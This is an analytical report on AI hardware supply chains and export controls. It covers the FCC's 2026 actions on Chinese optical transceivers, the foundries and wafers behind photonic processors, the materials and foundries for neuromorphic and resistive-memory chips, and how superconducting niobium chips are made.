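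On 22 July 2026 the FCC voted to bar devices that contain key hardware from listed Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026). Until then, another manufacturer's device could be approved with a Huawei chip inside. The rule covers "logic-bearing" hardware, which processes, stores or transmits digital data. Most fast transceivers probably fit that description, but the rule did not apply to those from Innolight or Eoptolink because neither company was listed, according to Guancha's *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026).

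Reuters reported on 4 August that the FCC was drafting a broader measure, a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Officials hoped to publish it within the year but could still change or shelve it, according to Gulf Times' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026). Innolight's shares fell as much as 16% the next day. The company said the FCC had issued no such document, and Eoptolink said it could not verify the report, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026).

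The July rule was due to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 11 September and to take effect 30 days later. It did not name the main Chinese transceiver companies. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) and several other articles reported that the companies had escaped. But the ban that Reuters described in August was a separate measure, and the FCC was still working on it in September.

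Some of the confusion comes from accounts such as 半导体产业纵横's, which says the FCC had already added transceivers themselves to the Covered List in July. According to Guancha, the July order mentions transceivers mainly as an example that outside commenters had raised. Guancha's account is more convincing, because the August draft would have been largely unnecessary if transceivers were already on the list.

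On 25 September two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a narrower bill to keep transceivers from Innolight and Eoptolink out of sensitive government systems, according to Alper (2026) in *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out*. The bill would give the government five years to comply and let the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense add other companies.

### Would a ban make data centres safer, or only later?

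The administration is concerned that China could use transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt service. The Pentagon has put Innolight on its list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. An industry source told Caijing that theft is almost impossible, because a transceiver converts signals and does not store or collect data.

That reply is fairly strong on theft, because a transceiver has no network connection of its own. It would have to hide stolen data in the traffic it carries, and encryption would make most of that data useless. The reply is weaker on disruption, because modern transceivers contain a small controller whose software the manufacturer can update, and malicious code could switch the laser off on a set date. An AI cluster may have hundreds of thousands of these modules, so the failure of even a few per cent at once could stop a training run.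 Data-centre operators could reduce the risk by checking the software themselves and mixing suppliers, but both take time and money.

The industry objects mainly that the ban would cause delays. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobbying group, said that many cloud companies had already bought their AI chips, which would sit idle without transceivers to connect them. Microsoft, which has 35 American data centres under construction, and other companies have lobbied against the ban, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). Coherent and Lumentum make competitive transceivers but not enough of them. Li (2026), in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out*, also warns of higher costs and idle GPUs.

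A rough calculation supports them. If Chinese companies make two-thirds of the world's transceivers and American buyers take 60% (an illustrative figure), replacing the Chinese supply to the United States would require all other manufacturers to increase their output by 80% and sell all of it to American buyers. The laser shortage described above would slow that increase further.

If the ban covers only new models, though, Miller's warning that it could nearly halt construction goes too far, because American buyers could still import the 800-gigabit modules that the FCC has already authorised. Whether they could import the first 1.6-terabit modules would depend on how the FCC defines a new model. The damage would grow over several years as the authorised models became obsolete.

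The administration is also considering a ban that starts with modules running at 3.2 terabits per second. Manufacturers don't expect to produce these in large numbers until 2028, so American companies would have about two years to expand. This threshold would answer most of the objection about delay, but it would leave today's Chinese modules in place, along with whatever risk they carry.

How the FCC words the ban matters almost as much. If the ban names Innolight and Eoptolink, it will probably reach their Thai and Malaysian plants too. If it applies to transceivers "produced in China", those plants might not be covered, although the FCC can also consider who designed a product and who controls its software. The FCC could instead list every foreign-made transceiver and exempt approved suppliers, as it has done with power inverters and advanced robots. Guancha points out that this would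 give American security officials the most control.

By 18 November the administration planned to press ahead despite opposition from Amazon, Google and Meta, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). The FCC had not yet announced a ban.

A ban on transceivers would not automatically cover a Chinese photonic processor. The July rule could block one that contained a chip from Huawei, and the FCC could later add photonic processors to the Covered List if a security agency asked it to. A transceiver ban might affect photonic computing mainly by giving Coherent, Fabrinet and their competitors a reason to build large assembly lines outside China. Developers of photonic processors could then hire the same engineers and use the same machines.

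## Which factories can make photonic chips?

Silicon photonics foundries operate in North America, Europe and Asia, and none of them needs the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that controls on AI chips depend on. The wavelength of light limits how small a photonic circuit can be. Infrared light with a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres in air has a wavelength of about 445 nanometres inside silicon, and a waveguide much narrower than that can't confine it. Designers therefore make waveguides about 450 nanometres wide and 220 nanometres high. The smallest features are usually the gaps of 150 to 200 nanometres where light passes between waveguides.

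The finest line a lithography machine can print is roughly kλ/NA wide, where λ is the wavelength of its light, NA measures how wide a cone of light its lens accepts, and k depends on the process. If k is 0.35, a machine with 193-nanometre light and an NA of 0.93 can print lines as narrow as 73 nanometres, while an older machine with 248-nanometre light and an NA of 0.8 can print lines of 109 nanometres. Factories use both kinds of machine for roughly the 180- to 45-nanometre generations of chips, which date from about 1999 to 2008.

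Photonic chips need smoother walls and more accurate dimensions than electronic chips. Rough walls scatter light, and the loss grows with the square of the roughness, so cutting the roughness from 2 nanometres to 1 removes three-quarters of the loss. Width errors shift the light's phase. If one of an interferometer's two 100-micrometre arms is on average 1 nanometre wider than the other, its effective refractive index is about 0.002 higher. At a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, its light then arrives 2π × 0.002 × 100/1.55, or 0.8 radians, late. That is a quarter of the delay that switches the output from bright to dark. Electronics can correct such errors, and Lightmatter built circuits to stabilise each of the roughly one million photonic components in its processor.

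In Electronic Design's *Is It Finally Time for Silicon Photonics to Shine?*, a GlobalFoundries executive called these problems totally separate from those of making the smallest transistors. The company has an interest in that view because it stopped trying to make the smallest transistors in 2018, but the physics supports the claim.

The American export controls that began in October 2022 focus on factories making logic chips at the 16- and 14-nanometre generations and below. Dutch licensing covers ASML's EUV machines and its better immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to focus 193-nanometre light more sharply. These rules don't cover the older machines that photonics can use, and Chinese factories already have many of them. Withholding immersion machines might leave Chinese photonic chips with more optical loss and more errors to correct, but it wouldn't stop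 their production.

### Who runs the production lines?

Companies that design silicon photonic circuits commonly have them made at TSMC, Tower or GlobalFoundries and then send them to a separate assembly company, according to Takahashi. Research centres offer shared runs, in which several customers put their designs on one wafer and split the cost.

| Foundry | Ownership | Photonic production | Wafer size | Service |
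|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | American; Abu Dhabi's Mubadala is the largest shareholder | New York, Singapore | 300 mm; 200 mm in Singapore | Volume production |
| Tower | Israeli | California, Texas, Japan, Israel | 200 mm; 300 mm in Japan | Volume production |
| TSMC | Taiwanese | Taiwan | 300 mm | Volume production for large customers |
| STMicroelectronics | Franco-Italian, with both states as shareholders | France | 300 mm | Volume production |
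| imec | Belgian research centre | Belgium | 200 and 300 mm | Shared runs, small volumes |
| AIM Photonics | American public-private institute | New York | 300 mm | Shared runs, small volumes |
| CUMEC | Chinese research centre | Chongqing | 200 mm | Shared runs, small volumes |

The United States has the largest share of these sites, but it would need at least Taiwan, Israel, Japan and France to join it in denying foundry services to a particular country. China would be the hardest target because it has its own production lines. *Scalable and compact photonic neural chip with low learning-capability-loss* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), by staff of CUMEC, describes a photonic neural network whose number of interferometers grows with N log₂N instead of N². For 64 inputs, it needs roughly 400 interferometers instead of 4,000. A research chip does not prove volume production, however, and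 Chinese foundries still trail TSMC and GlobalFoundries in silicon photonics.

In November 2025 GlobalFoundries bought Singapore's Advanced Micro Foundry and became the largest specialist silicon photonics foundry by revenue, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *GlobalFoundries acquires advanced micro foundry to expand silicon photonics leadership*. Singapore's competition regulator, CCS (2026), cleared the purchase in April after finding that the companies' combined market share was low and that customers had several other viable suppliers.

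That finding covers foundry services for plug-in transceivers and applies best to customers who haven't yet chosen a foundry. The merging companies argued that customers often use several foundries and can switch during the "initial engagement process", according to CCS's *Acquisition by GlobalFoundries Singapore Pte. Ltd. of Advanced Micro Foundry Pte. Ltd* (2026). A company moving a finished processor has to redesign it for the new foundry's process and retest it.

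The US government is also taking a stake in GlobalFoundries that should reach about 7%, according to *GlobalFoundries Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Johansen, 2026). The company will redirect $955 million of an earlier federal award to photonics, silicon-germanium and packaging in New York and Vermont. I-Connect007 reported a letter of intent for another $300 million for silicon photonics. The stake gives the government little new legal power, because it can already restrict exports from American factories, but the money will keep more production within US jurisdiction.

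### Is there any capacity left?

For the next two years, a start-up may find production capacity harder to get than a government's permission. Tower Semiconductor (2026) announced in May that its largest customers had signed contracts for $1.3 billion of silicon photonics in 2027, prepaid $290 million, and committed to more for 2028. Tower is spending $920 million on equipment to raise its output of photonic wafers to more than five times the rate of late 2025. Converge Digest reports that by early 2026 customers had reserved, or were reserving, over 70% of that capacity through 2028. Nvidia is one of Tower's partners and has also invested in Lumentum and Coherent.

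GlobalFoundries expects about $500 million of photonics revenue in 2026 and an annual rate of about $1 billion by the end of 2027, Johansen reports. Tower's signed contracts alone exceed that, so GlobalFoundries may soon lose first place. GlobalFoundries plans to triple its photonics capacity during 2027, mainly for demand in 2028 and later. Its chief executive, Tim Breen, said "the whole industry is in short supply" (Dina, 2026, *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%*). STMicroelectronics began high-volume production of its newest photonic process in March 2026 and plans to quadruple output by 2027, according to Live in the Future.

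Tower's expansion in Japan suggests how long new capacity takes. Evertiq's *Tower Semiconductor announces capacity expansion in Japan* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the company said it would convert its Arai plant to 300-millimetre photonic wafers, with support from the Japanese government, and have it fully ready in the fourth quarter of 2027. That is about 15 months, but Tower already knew the process and owned the building. The plant had stood idle since July 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tower Semiconductor revives shuttered Panasonic-era fab*. Tower also wants to build a new factory nearby, but it has signed no definitive agreement and doesn't expect much profit from it before 2029.

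A newcomer would take even longer because it would have to learn many manufacturing steps. PsiQuantum's quantum chips go through more than twenty rounds of lithography and hundreds of other steps at GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta, New York, according to PostQuantum's *The Fab's Hidden Supply Chain*. Those chips include superconducting detectors that a photonic processor doesn't need, but an ordinary photonic chip also requires many steps.

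### The wafers underneath

Silicon photonics foundries start with silicon-on-insulator (SOI) wafers, which have a thin film of crystalline silicon on a layer of glass. The foundry etches the film into waveguides, and the glass keeps the light from leaking into the thick silicon below. In a typical waveguide, the stray light more than halves with every 50 nanometres of depth. Light spreads further at bends and couplers, so photonic wafers usually have 2 or 3 micrometres of glass. Most SOI wafers for electronics have far less, so a foundry can't use those instead. The silicon film must also be extremely even, because a change of 1 nanometre in its thickness disturbs the light more than the same change in a waveguide's width.

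Soitec in France is the leading supplier of SOI wafers. It splits thin films from silicon crystals much as manufacturers do for thin-film lithium niobate, but with hydrogen ions. Soitec has factories in France and Singapore, so both governments can control exports. Its main competitors include Shin-Etsu in Japan and GlobalWafers in Taiwan. In China, Shanghai Simgui has made 200-millimetre SOI wafers under a licence from Soitec, but it is unclear how many photonic-quality 300-millimetre wafers Chinese companies can supply.

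Soitec is probably more of a chokepoint than any single foundry. If France and Singapore stopped its exports, Shin-Etsu and GlobalWafers would struggle to replace them quickly, and each foundry would have to test the replacement wafers before using them. But most SOI wafers go into phones' radio chips, so officials would have to single out photonic wafers by the thickness of their layers. Customers could also stockpile the wafers, which keep well in sealed boxes.

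Some photonic chips don't need SOI. Foundries can deposit silicon nitride waveguides on an ordinary silicon wafer covered with glass, and the quantum computing companies Xanadu and QuiX use silicon nitride for their chips. But silicon nitride can't form the fast modulators that silicon can, and germanium detectors need crystalline silicon to grow on. A processor made this way would need modulators and detectors made from another material or placed on a second chip.

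### Where did the parts of Lightmatter's processor come from?

Lightmatter's package contains six chips. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes four photonic cores, each of which multiplies by a 128-by-128 matrix, stacked with control electronics made on a 12-nanometre process. If each core is a separate chip, the other two are control chips. Liu, Hua and their colleagues work for Lightelligence, a competitor, but their description is consistent with Lightmatter's own.

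GlobalFoundries made Lightmatter's chips, according to The Star's *Lightmatter shows new type of computer chip* (2025). GlobalFoundries makes 12-nanometre chips only at Malta, so the control chips almost certainly came from there. The photonic chips may have come from Malta or from a plant in East Fishkill, New York, that GlobalFoundries has since sold to the American company onsemi.

Each server holds up to eight photonic processors and two Intel Xeon processors, which Intel makes largely in its own factories. The American government therefore had jurisdiction over the factories that made most of this computer's processing chips, both photonic and electronic. The Xeons also need ordinary memory chips, which come mostly from the same three companies that make high-bandwidth memory.

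*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller processor with parts from more countries. Imec made the photonic chip on a shared manufacturing run, using modulators and detectors from its standard designs. The light source came from the Swiss start-up Enlightra. To drive the chip and read its results, the team bought a circuit board whose main processor was designed by the American company AMD and made on TSMC's 16-nanometre line. The photonic chip has nine inputs and three outputs. It recognised handwritten digits with 98.1% accuracy, but everyday objects in small photographs with only 72.0%.

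Shared runs like imec's make prototypes hard to block, because a research group can get a photonic chip without owning a factory or placing a large order, as long as the foundry accepts its design. A government could require foundries to record who submits designs for matrix processors. But transceivers, sensors and processors share many components, so someone would have to examine the circuits to tell the designs apart.

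### Do the electronic chips preserve today's chokepoints?

Photonic processors still need a great deal of conventional silicon. Lightmatter's package has 50 billion transistors. An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 billion but does about 15 times as much arithmetic per second, so Lightmatter's design needs about nine times as many transistors for the same amount of arithmetic. Later designs will probably need fewer, since this is an early processor.

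The processors would also need many wafers. If each photonic chip covers 350 square millimetres, about 165 fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. If half of them work, one wafer supplies about 20 processors, so a million processors need roughly 50,000 SOI wafers. At an assumed $5,000 per finished wafer, these would cost $250 million, half of GlobalFoundries' photonics revenue in 2026. Matching a million H100s would take 15 million processors, whose photonic wafers would cost $3.75 billion, more than Tower's signed contracts and GlobalFoundries' planned sales for 2027 combined. It would also take 30 million control chips, compared with a million GPU chips for the H100s.

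The control chips do not have to come from TSMC's most advanced lines. Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC can also make 12- to 16-nanometre chips, although export controls make it harder for SMIC to expand. Lightelligence's PACE uses a 28-nanometre control chip, which several Chinese foundries could make. Converters between analog and digital signals benefit less from smaller transistors than ordinary logic does, so designers have less reason to pay for the newest generation. TSMC's share of about 90% in advanced chips would therefore give much less control over photonic processors than over GPUs.

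Converters limit how much energy a photonic processor can save. In Meyer and colleagues' system, the converters and amplifiers use most of the power, and the whole system performs 0.022 trillion operations per second per watt. Nvidia's ratings for its H200 GPU work out to 5.65 trillion, about 250 times as many. The gap should narrow in larger processors, because multiplying by a matrix ten times as large in each dimension takes a hundred times as much arithmetic but only about ten times as many converters.

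Memory is the existing chokepoint most likely to remain in photonic computing. Lightmatter's four cores hold 65,536 weights at a time (4 × 128 × 128). Running a language model with 8 billion weights would require reloading the cores about 122,000 times for each pass through the network. The weights have to come from electronic memory, and a processor that runs such models quickly will need high-bandwidth memory for the same reason a GPU does. Faster optical arithmetic increases this need because the processor finishes with each set of weights sooner.

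Photonic processors would still need advanced packaging like that used for GPUs. This often includes a silicon interposer, a base that connects chips placed side by side. TSMC dominates advanced packaging, but Johansen reports that GlobalFoundries will make interposers for it in Malta, New York, from the first half of 2028. The United States would then have direct jurisdiction over some of the interposer supply.

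A designer can avoid separate control chips by putting the transistors and photonic components on the same chip. GlobalFoundries' Fotonix process does this at the 45-nanometre generation but still needs an external laser, according to Moyer in *GF Fotonix Unites CMOS, Photonics*. Chaudhury, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built a test chip that combines the two, described in *Monolithic Silicon‐Photonics Sign‐Sign Dot‐Product Circuits*. It used 2.22 picojoules per bit for each multiplication and addition, while an H100 uses about 1.4 picojoules for a full 16-bit multiplication and addition. The researchers are aiming for tens of femtojoules, around a hundredth of what their test chip used.

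The larger difficulty is that older transistors take up more space. At the 45-nanometre generation, a square millimetre holds roughly 3 million transistors, so the 50 billion in Lightmatter's package would cover almost 17,000 square millimetres, about 20 times the area of the largest chip a lithography machine can normally print in one exposure. A processor made entirely on older lines would have far fewer transistors, and so less memory on the chip and less digital logic to correct the optics' errors.

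## Do neuromorphic chips need anything that ordinary chips do not?

Most neuromorphic chips need nothing that ordinary chips do not. They are digital silicon chips with ordinary transistors and on-chip memory, and the foundries that make them also make chips for phones and cars. A smaller, mostly experimental group stores weights in new kinds of memory cell, which need a few more materials and manufacturing steps.

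### Who makes the digital chips?

In *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) compare their own 22-nanometre chip with Intel's 7-nanometre Loihi 2. Most other leading designs fall between 12 and 28 nanometres.

| Chip | Developer | Process | Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Intel | 7 nm | Intel, United States |
| NorthPole | IBM | 12 nm | GlobalFoundries, United States |
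| SpiNNaker2 | Dresden University of Technology and University of Manchester | 22 nm | GlobalFoundries, Germany |
| Darwin 3 | Zhejiang University | 22 nm | Probably GlobalFoundries |
| Akida | BrainChip, Australia | 28 nm | TSMC, Taiwan |
| Tianjic | Tsinghua University | 28 nm | UMC, Taiwan |

Of these chips, only Loihi 2 needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Chinese factories already make 28-nanometre chips in large numbers, so if foreign foundries refused to serve the two Chinese universities, the universities could redesign their chips for a domestic foundry.

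China also has the largest neuromorphic machine by neuron count, Darwin Monkey. It joins 960 Darwin 3 chips, simulates more than 2 billion neurons and uses about 2,000 watts, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). But neuron count is a poor guide to performance, because a machine can simulate many neurons that do very little.

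### A rack that runs language models without high-bandwidth memory

IBM has measured NorthPole on the kind of work that GPUs do. The chip doesn't use spikes, but it spreads its memory among its computing cores and keeps a network's weights on the chip while the network runs. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole chips that uses 30 kilowatts. The rack ran three copies of a language model with 8 billion weights. Each copy served 28 users at once and gave each of them a new token (a word or part of one) every 2.8 milliseconds. The rack produced 30,000 tokens a second, using about 1 joule for each.

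IBM's rack contains no high-bandwidth memory, which three companies control, but it needs far more silicon as a result. Each chip has only 224 megabytes of memory, so one copy of the 8-billion-weight model takes 84 chips. DeBole and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion weights, would take 440. OpenAI designed that model to fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. The 440 chips would cover 352,000 square millimetres, over 400 times the area of an Nvidia H100, and could do roughly 45 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as one H100. A buyer who needed less speed would still have to pay for all 440 chips, because fewer couldn't hold the model.

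Everything around the chips is standard data-centre equipment. Each server has two Intel Xeon processors, a terabyte of ordinary memory and network adapters from Mellanox, which Nvidia owns.

### How does a resistive cell store a weight?

A resistive memory cell is a film of insulator, often hafnium oxide, between two metal electrodes. On first use, a fairly high voltage drives oxygen out of the film, and the gaps line up into a thin conducting filament. A later voltage pulse breaks the filament near one end, which raises the resistance, and another pulse reconnects it. Pyo (2026), in *RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Devices for Artificial-Intelligence Hardware*, describes two competing explanations for the break. Either the voltage moves charged oxygen atoms back into the gaps, or heat from the current dissolves the filament. The cell keeps its resistance when the power is off.

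A partly mended filament gives an intermediate resistance. *Atomic‐Scale Mechanisms of Multi‐Resistance States in HfOx‐Based RRAM* describes setting cells to eight resistance levels, enough to store three bits per cell, by sending a pulse, checking the resistance and repeating until it was right.

An array of these cells can multiply and add without moving the weights. The current through a cell is I = GV, where V is the voltage and G is the conductance, the inverse of the resistance. If two cells with conductances of 50 and 20 microsiemens receive 0.2 and 0.1 volts, they pass 10 and 2 microamperes. A wire that collects both currents carries 12 microamperes, which represents the weighted sum. Negative weights and conversion to digital numbers need the same extra circuits as in a photonic processor.

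Other cells store weights differently. A phase-change cell heats an alloy of germanium, antimony and tellurium to switch it between a crystal, which conducts well, and a glass, which doesn't. A ferroelectric cell uses an electric field to shift atoms in a special form of hafnium oxide, and they stay shifted after the field is removed. A magnetic cell has two thin magnets, and its resistance depends on whether they point the same way, so it normally stores only a 0 or a 1.

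### Adding the cells to an ordinary wafer

A foundry builds transistors first and then stacks layers of copper wiring on top. The new cells go into the wiring, so the transistors don't have to change. *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array* gives the steps for a 130-nanometre chip. After the fifth layer of copper, the manufacturer covers the wafer with silicon nitride, opens small holes in it, fills them with titanium nitride and polishes the surface flat. It then deposits hafnium oxide and a second layer of titanium nitride, etches them into tiny pillars and adds the last layer of copper. The main restriction is heat, because temperatures much above 400 °C damage copper wiring. The process in *All-in-One Analog AI Hardware* (2025) deposits hafnium oxide at 300 °C.

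Two factories can share the work of making a neuromorphic chip. For the chip in *Analog Alchemy* (2024), STMicroelectronics made the transistors and the first four layers of wiring, and the French research centre CEA-Leti added the memory and the rest. *OTTER* (2026) added tantalum-oxide cells to a finished 28-nanometre chip from TSMC. A government that wanted to restrict such memory therefore could not rely on the first foundry to know what its wafers were for.

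### Which foundries sell it?

Several foundries already offer resistive or magnetic memory, mainly as a replacement for the flash memory in small controllers.

| Foundry | Production | Resistive memory | Magnetic memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 22 nm; 6 nm planned | 22 and 16 nm; 5 nm planned |
| UMC | Taiwan | 22 nm | 22 nm |
| GlobalFoundries | Germany | 22 nm | 22 nm |
| Samsung | South Korea | None on general offer | 28 nm |

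In May 2025, MRAM-Info's *Embedded MRAM* reported TSMC's plans for the smaller sizes. TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) reported that TSMC and the Dutch company NXP had introduced 16-nanometre chips with magnetic memory for cars. eMemory and UMC (2023) announced that their resistive memory had passed qualification tests at 22 nanometres. GlobalFoundries planned to begin volume production of its own resistive memory in 2026, according to RRAM-Info's *GlobalFoundries announced that its 22FDX+ with RRAM technology is now available*.

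More suppliers of resistive memory are coming. RRAM-Info reports that Texas Instruments has licensed the technology from the Israeli company Weebit Nano and that onsemi has begun qualifying it. In China, SMIC made samples of 40-nanometre resistive memory with the American start-up Crossbar in 2017.

Phase-change memory has fewer backers. Intel gave up Optane, its phase-change memory, while foundries were turning to resistive and magnetic cells, according to Design & Reuse's *Low-Power Apps, Foundries Eye Emerging Memories*. STMicroelectronics still uses phase-change memory in controllers for cars.

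Storing program code is much easier than storing analog weights, because each memory cell that stores code only has to hold a 0 or a 1. According to AI Spectrum India's *TetraMem advances edge AI with multi level RRAM computing SoC*, the American start-up TetraMem has worked with TSMC since 2019 on cells that hold many levels, and planned to send customers samples of its 22-nanometre chips in the second half of 2026. In October 2026 it completed the design of a 12-nanometre chip that holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights, so an 8-billion-weight language model would need at least 125 of those chips.

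TetraMem's seven years of work suggest that an accurate, reliable manufacturing process is the hardest part to replace. But foundries in at least four countries already make simpler versions, so no single government could withhold the technology for long.

### How much hafnium, tantalum or tellurium does a chip use?

The films are so thin that they contain very little material. The table below assumes that each film covers a whole 300-millimetre wafer, with the same chip size and losses as in the earlier estimate for germanium detectors. The hafnium oxide is 5 nanometres thick, as in *Analog Alchemy*. The tantalum figure assumes 18 nanometres of metal and 7 nanometres of oxide, as in *OTTER*, and the last two rows assume an illustrative 50-nanometre film of phase-change alloy.

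| Element | In the film on one wafer | Needed for a million processors | Annual supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hafnium | 3 mg | 1 kg | 72 tonnes of unwrought metal imported by the United States |
| Tantalum | 25 mg | 8 kg | 2,500 tonnes mined worldwide |
| Tellurium | 13 mg | 4 kg | About 1,000 tonnes refined worldwide |
| Germanium | 3 mg | 1 kg | More than 100 tonnes worldwide, on older estimates |

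Tellurium has the most concentrated supply of the first three. China refined 80% of the world's output in 2025, mostly as a by-product of copper, according to *Tellurium*, a US Geological Survey summary (Flanagan, 2026). China has required export licences for tellurium since 4 February 2025, under the same announcement that covers indium phosphide. Licences typically take 45 days, and an exporter needs a new one whenever the recipient or the use changes. The average price in Europe rose 84% in 2025, to $150 per kilogram.

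Even so, the controls are unlikely to affect neuromorphic chips. At $150 per kilogram, the tellurium on a wafer costs a fifth of a cent. Solar panels use 70% of the world's tellurium, and a square metre of cadmium telluride panel contains about 8 grams, enough to coat 600 wafers. Countries other than China refine over 200 tonnes of tellurium a year. The licensing rules may not cover the phase-change alloy that chip factories buy. The text in SMM's *Export Controls Imposed on Tungsten, Tellurium, Bismuth, Molybdenum, and Indium-Related Items* (2025) lists tellurium metal and three compounds with cadmium, zinc or mercury, but not the alloy.

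China has suspended its ban on selling the alloy's other two elements, germanium and antimony, to the United States. The suspension did not cover the tellurium rules, which Pillsbury listed as still in force in November 2025.

Tantalum's supply is more fragile. *Tantalum* (Friedline, 2026) estimates that the Democratic Republic of the Congo mined 1,300 of the world's 2,500 tonnes in 2025. The M23 rebel group has controlled the important Rubaya mine there since April 2024, and part of the mine collapsed in January 2026, according to Argus' *Rubaya mine collapse tantalum supply chain*. By March, tantalum ore prices were at their highest in more than two decades, according to Reuters' *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears* (2026). China mines little tantalum but supplied 47% of US imports of the metal and its powder from 2021 to 2024.

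Hafnium occurs with zirconium, and companies separate the two mainly to make zirconium for nuclear reactors. Johnston (2026), in *Zirconium and Hafnium*, could find no figure for world output. The price of hafnium rose from $781 per kilogram in 2021 to $6,130 in 2023 and was $3,800 in 2025, so this market is evidently easy to disrupt. But the United States has producers in Oregon and Utah, and it imports more than twice as much hafnium from Germany as from China.

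The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which 48 governments coordinate nuclear-related exports, lists hafnium compounds that are more than 60% hafnium by weight. That includes hafnium oxide, which is 85% hafnium, but not hafnium tetrachloride, one of the chemicals that factories use to deposit the oxide, which is 56% hafnium.

Ordinary chips also use hafnium and tantalum. Hafnium oxide insulates the switching electrode in most transistors from the 28-nanometre generation onward, and tantalum keeps copper wiring from contaminating the silicon. A country that cut off either metal to stop neuromorphic computing would threaten the whole chip industry first.

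### Would controls on chip factories still work?

Neuromorphic computing can be seen as preserving today's chokepoints, because its chips come from the same factories as other chips, or as weakening them, because older factories are good enough. SpiNNaker2 is a useful test because its designers compared a 22-nanometre chip with a GPU.

SpiNNaker2 looks surprisingly energy-efficient for a chip made on an older process. It performs 2.77 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt when all the data are already on the chip. Scholze and colleagues list 2.70 trillion for the 12-nanometre NorthPole, and Nvidia's ratings for the H100 work out to about 2.8 trillion. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 6.4 trillion for SpiNNaker2, but the designers' own measurements are probably more reliable.

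Results on complete tasks vary widely. A small language model designed to keep most of its neurons inactive used 65 millijoules per run on SpiNNaker2 and 1,190 on an Nvidia A100, a GPU from 2020, although SpiNNaker2 took eight times as long. On a large matrix multiplication of the kind that today's language models rely on, SpiNNaker2 had to keep fetching data from outside memory, and it used four times as much energy as the A100 and took 720 times as long. The A100 was drawing less than half of its rated power, so the GPU's advantage would probably have been larger at full load.

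About 600 SpiNNaker2 chips fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. Matching one A100 on that multiplication would take about 720 of them, or 1.2 wafers, even if every chip worked and they shared the job perfectly. One wafer holds about 60 A100s. Matching a million A100s would take 1.2 million wafers, or two years' output from a factory that makes 50,000 a month. A determined government could afford that many wafers, but it would also need software to divide the work among 720 million chips. The largest SpiNNaker2 machine, in Dresden, has 35,000 chips, and its developers are still writing the software to use them together.

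Older factories are therefore good enough to make neuromorphic chips for sensors, robots and neural networks whose neurons are mostly inactive, and controls on advanced chipmaking will do little to stop those uses. For today's large language models, older factories are a very expensive substitute for advanced ones, though that could change if developers switched to models whose neurons are much less active.

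NorthPole is a more practical way around the controls on memory, but its 12-nanometre process falls within the range that American rules on Chinese chip factories target.

Governments keep the most control over training, because developers still train most neuromorphic models on GPUs. A country could avoid much of that work by downloading a finished model, such as IBM's 8-billion-weight model or gpt-oss-120b, which are both free. However, IBM had to retrain its model briefly to keep it accurate with 4-bit weights.

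## Who can manufacture superconducting digital chips?

Six production lines do most of the world's work on superconducting digital chips. Three are in the United States, and Japan, China and Belgium have one each. Governments pay for much of this work, and none of the lines has produced a chip that could compete with a GPU.

### How to build a niobium chip

A superconducting chip has no transistors, so it consists almost entirely of what an ordinary chip maker would call wiring. The best-documented manufacturing process comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre in Massachusetts that works mainly for the US Defense Department. *Advanced Fabrication Processes for Superconducting Very Large Scale Integrated Circuits* (Tolpygo, Bolkhovsky and colleagues, 2015) describes how the laboratory builds eight layers of niobium on a 200-millimetre silicon wafer.

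The first step is sputtering, in which ions knock atoms off a block of niobium and the atoms settle on the wafer in a film 200 nanometres thick. Ultraviolet light prints the circuit pattern, and a chlorine plasma etches away the unwanted metal. The laboratory then covers the pattern with a thick layer of glass, polishes it flat and checks its thickness at 49 points. Holes etched through the glass let the next layer of niobium touch the one below.

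Five wiring layers lie under the junctions. To make the junctions, the laboratory deposits niobium and a little aluminium, oxidises the surface of the aluminium to form a layer about 1 nanometre thick, and adds more niobium on top. It etches the upper niobium into discs as small as 700 nanometres across, and each disc becomes a Josephson junction. A molybdenum resistor beside the junction damps it, so that the voltage returns to zero after each pulse. Two more niobium layers complete the circuit, and metal pads connect it to the outside.

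The polishing matters because all the junctions have to switch at nearly the same current. Junctions above patterned wires had about 1% higher conductance than junctions above flat metal. Tolpygo and colleagues calculate that steps of only 8 nanometres in the glass could explain the difference.

### Why ordinary foundries don't offer it

Equipment is not the obstacle to making superconducting digital chips. Lincoln Laboratory uses standard machines from Applied Materials, Novellus and Canon. Its lithography machine uses 248-nanometre light, like the older machines that can make photonic chips. For its finest lines, 150 nanometres wide, it uses a 193-nanometre machine from ASML. The process does not need extreme-ultraviolet light.

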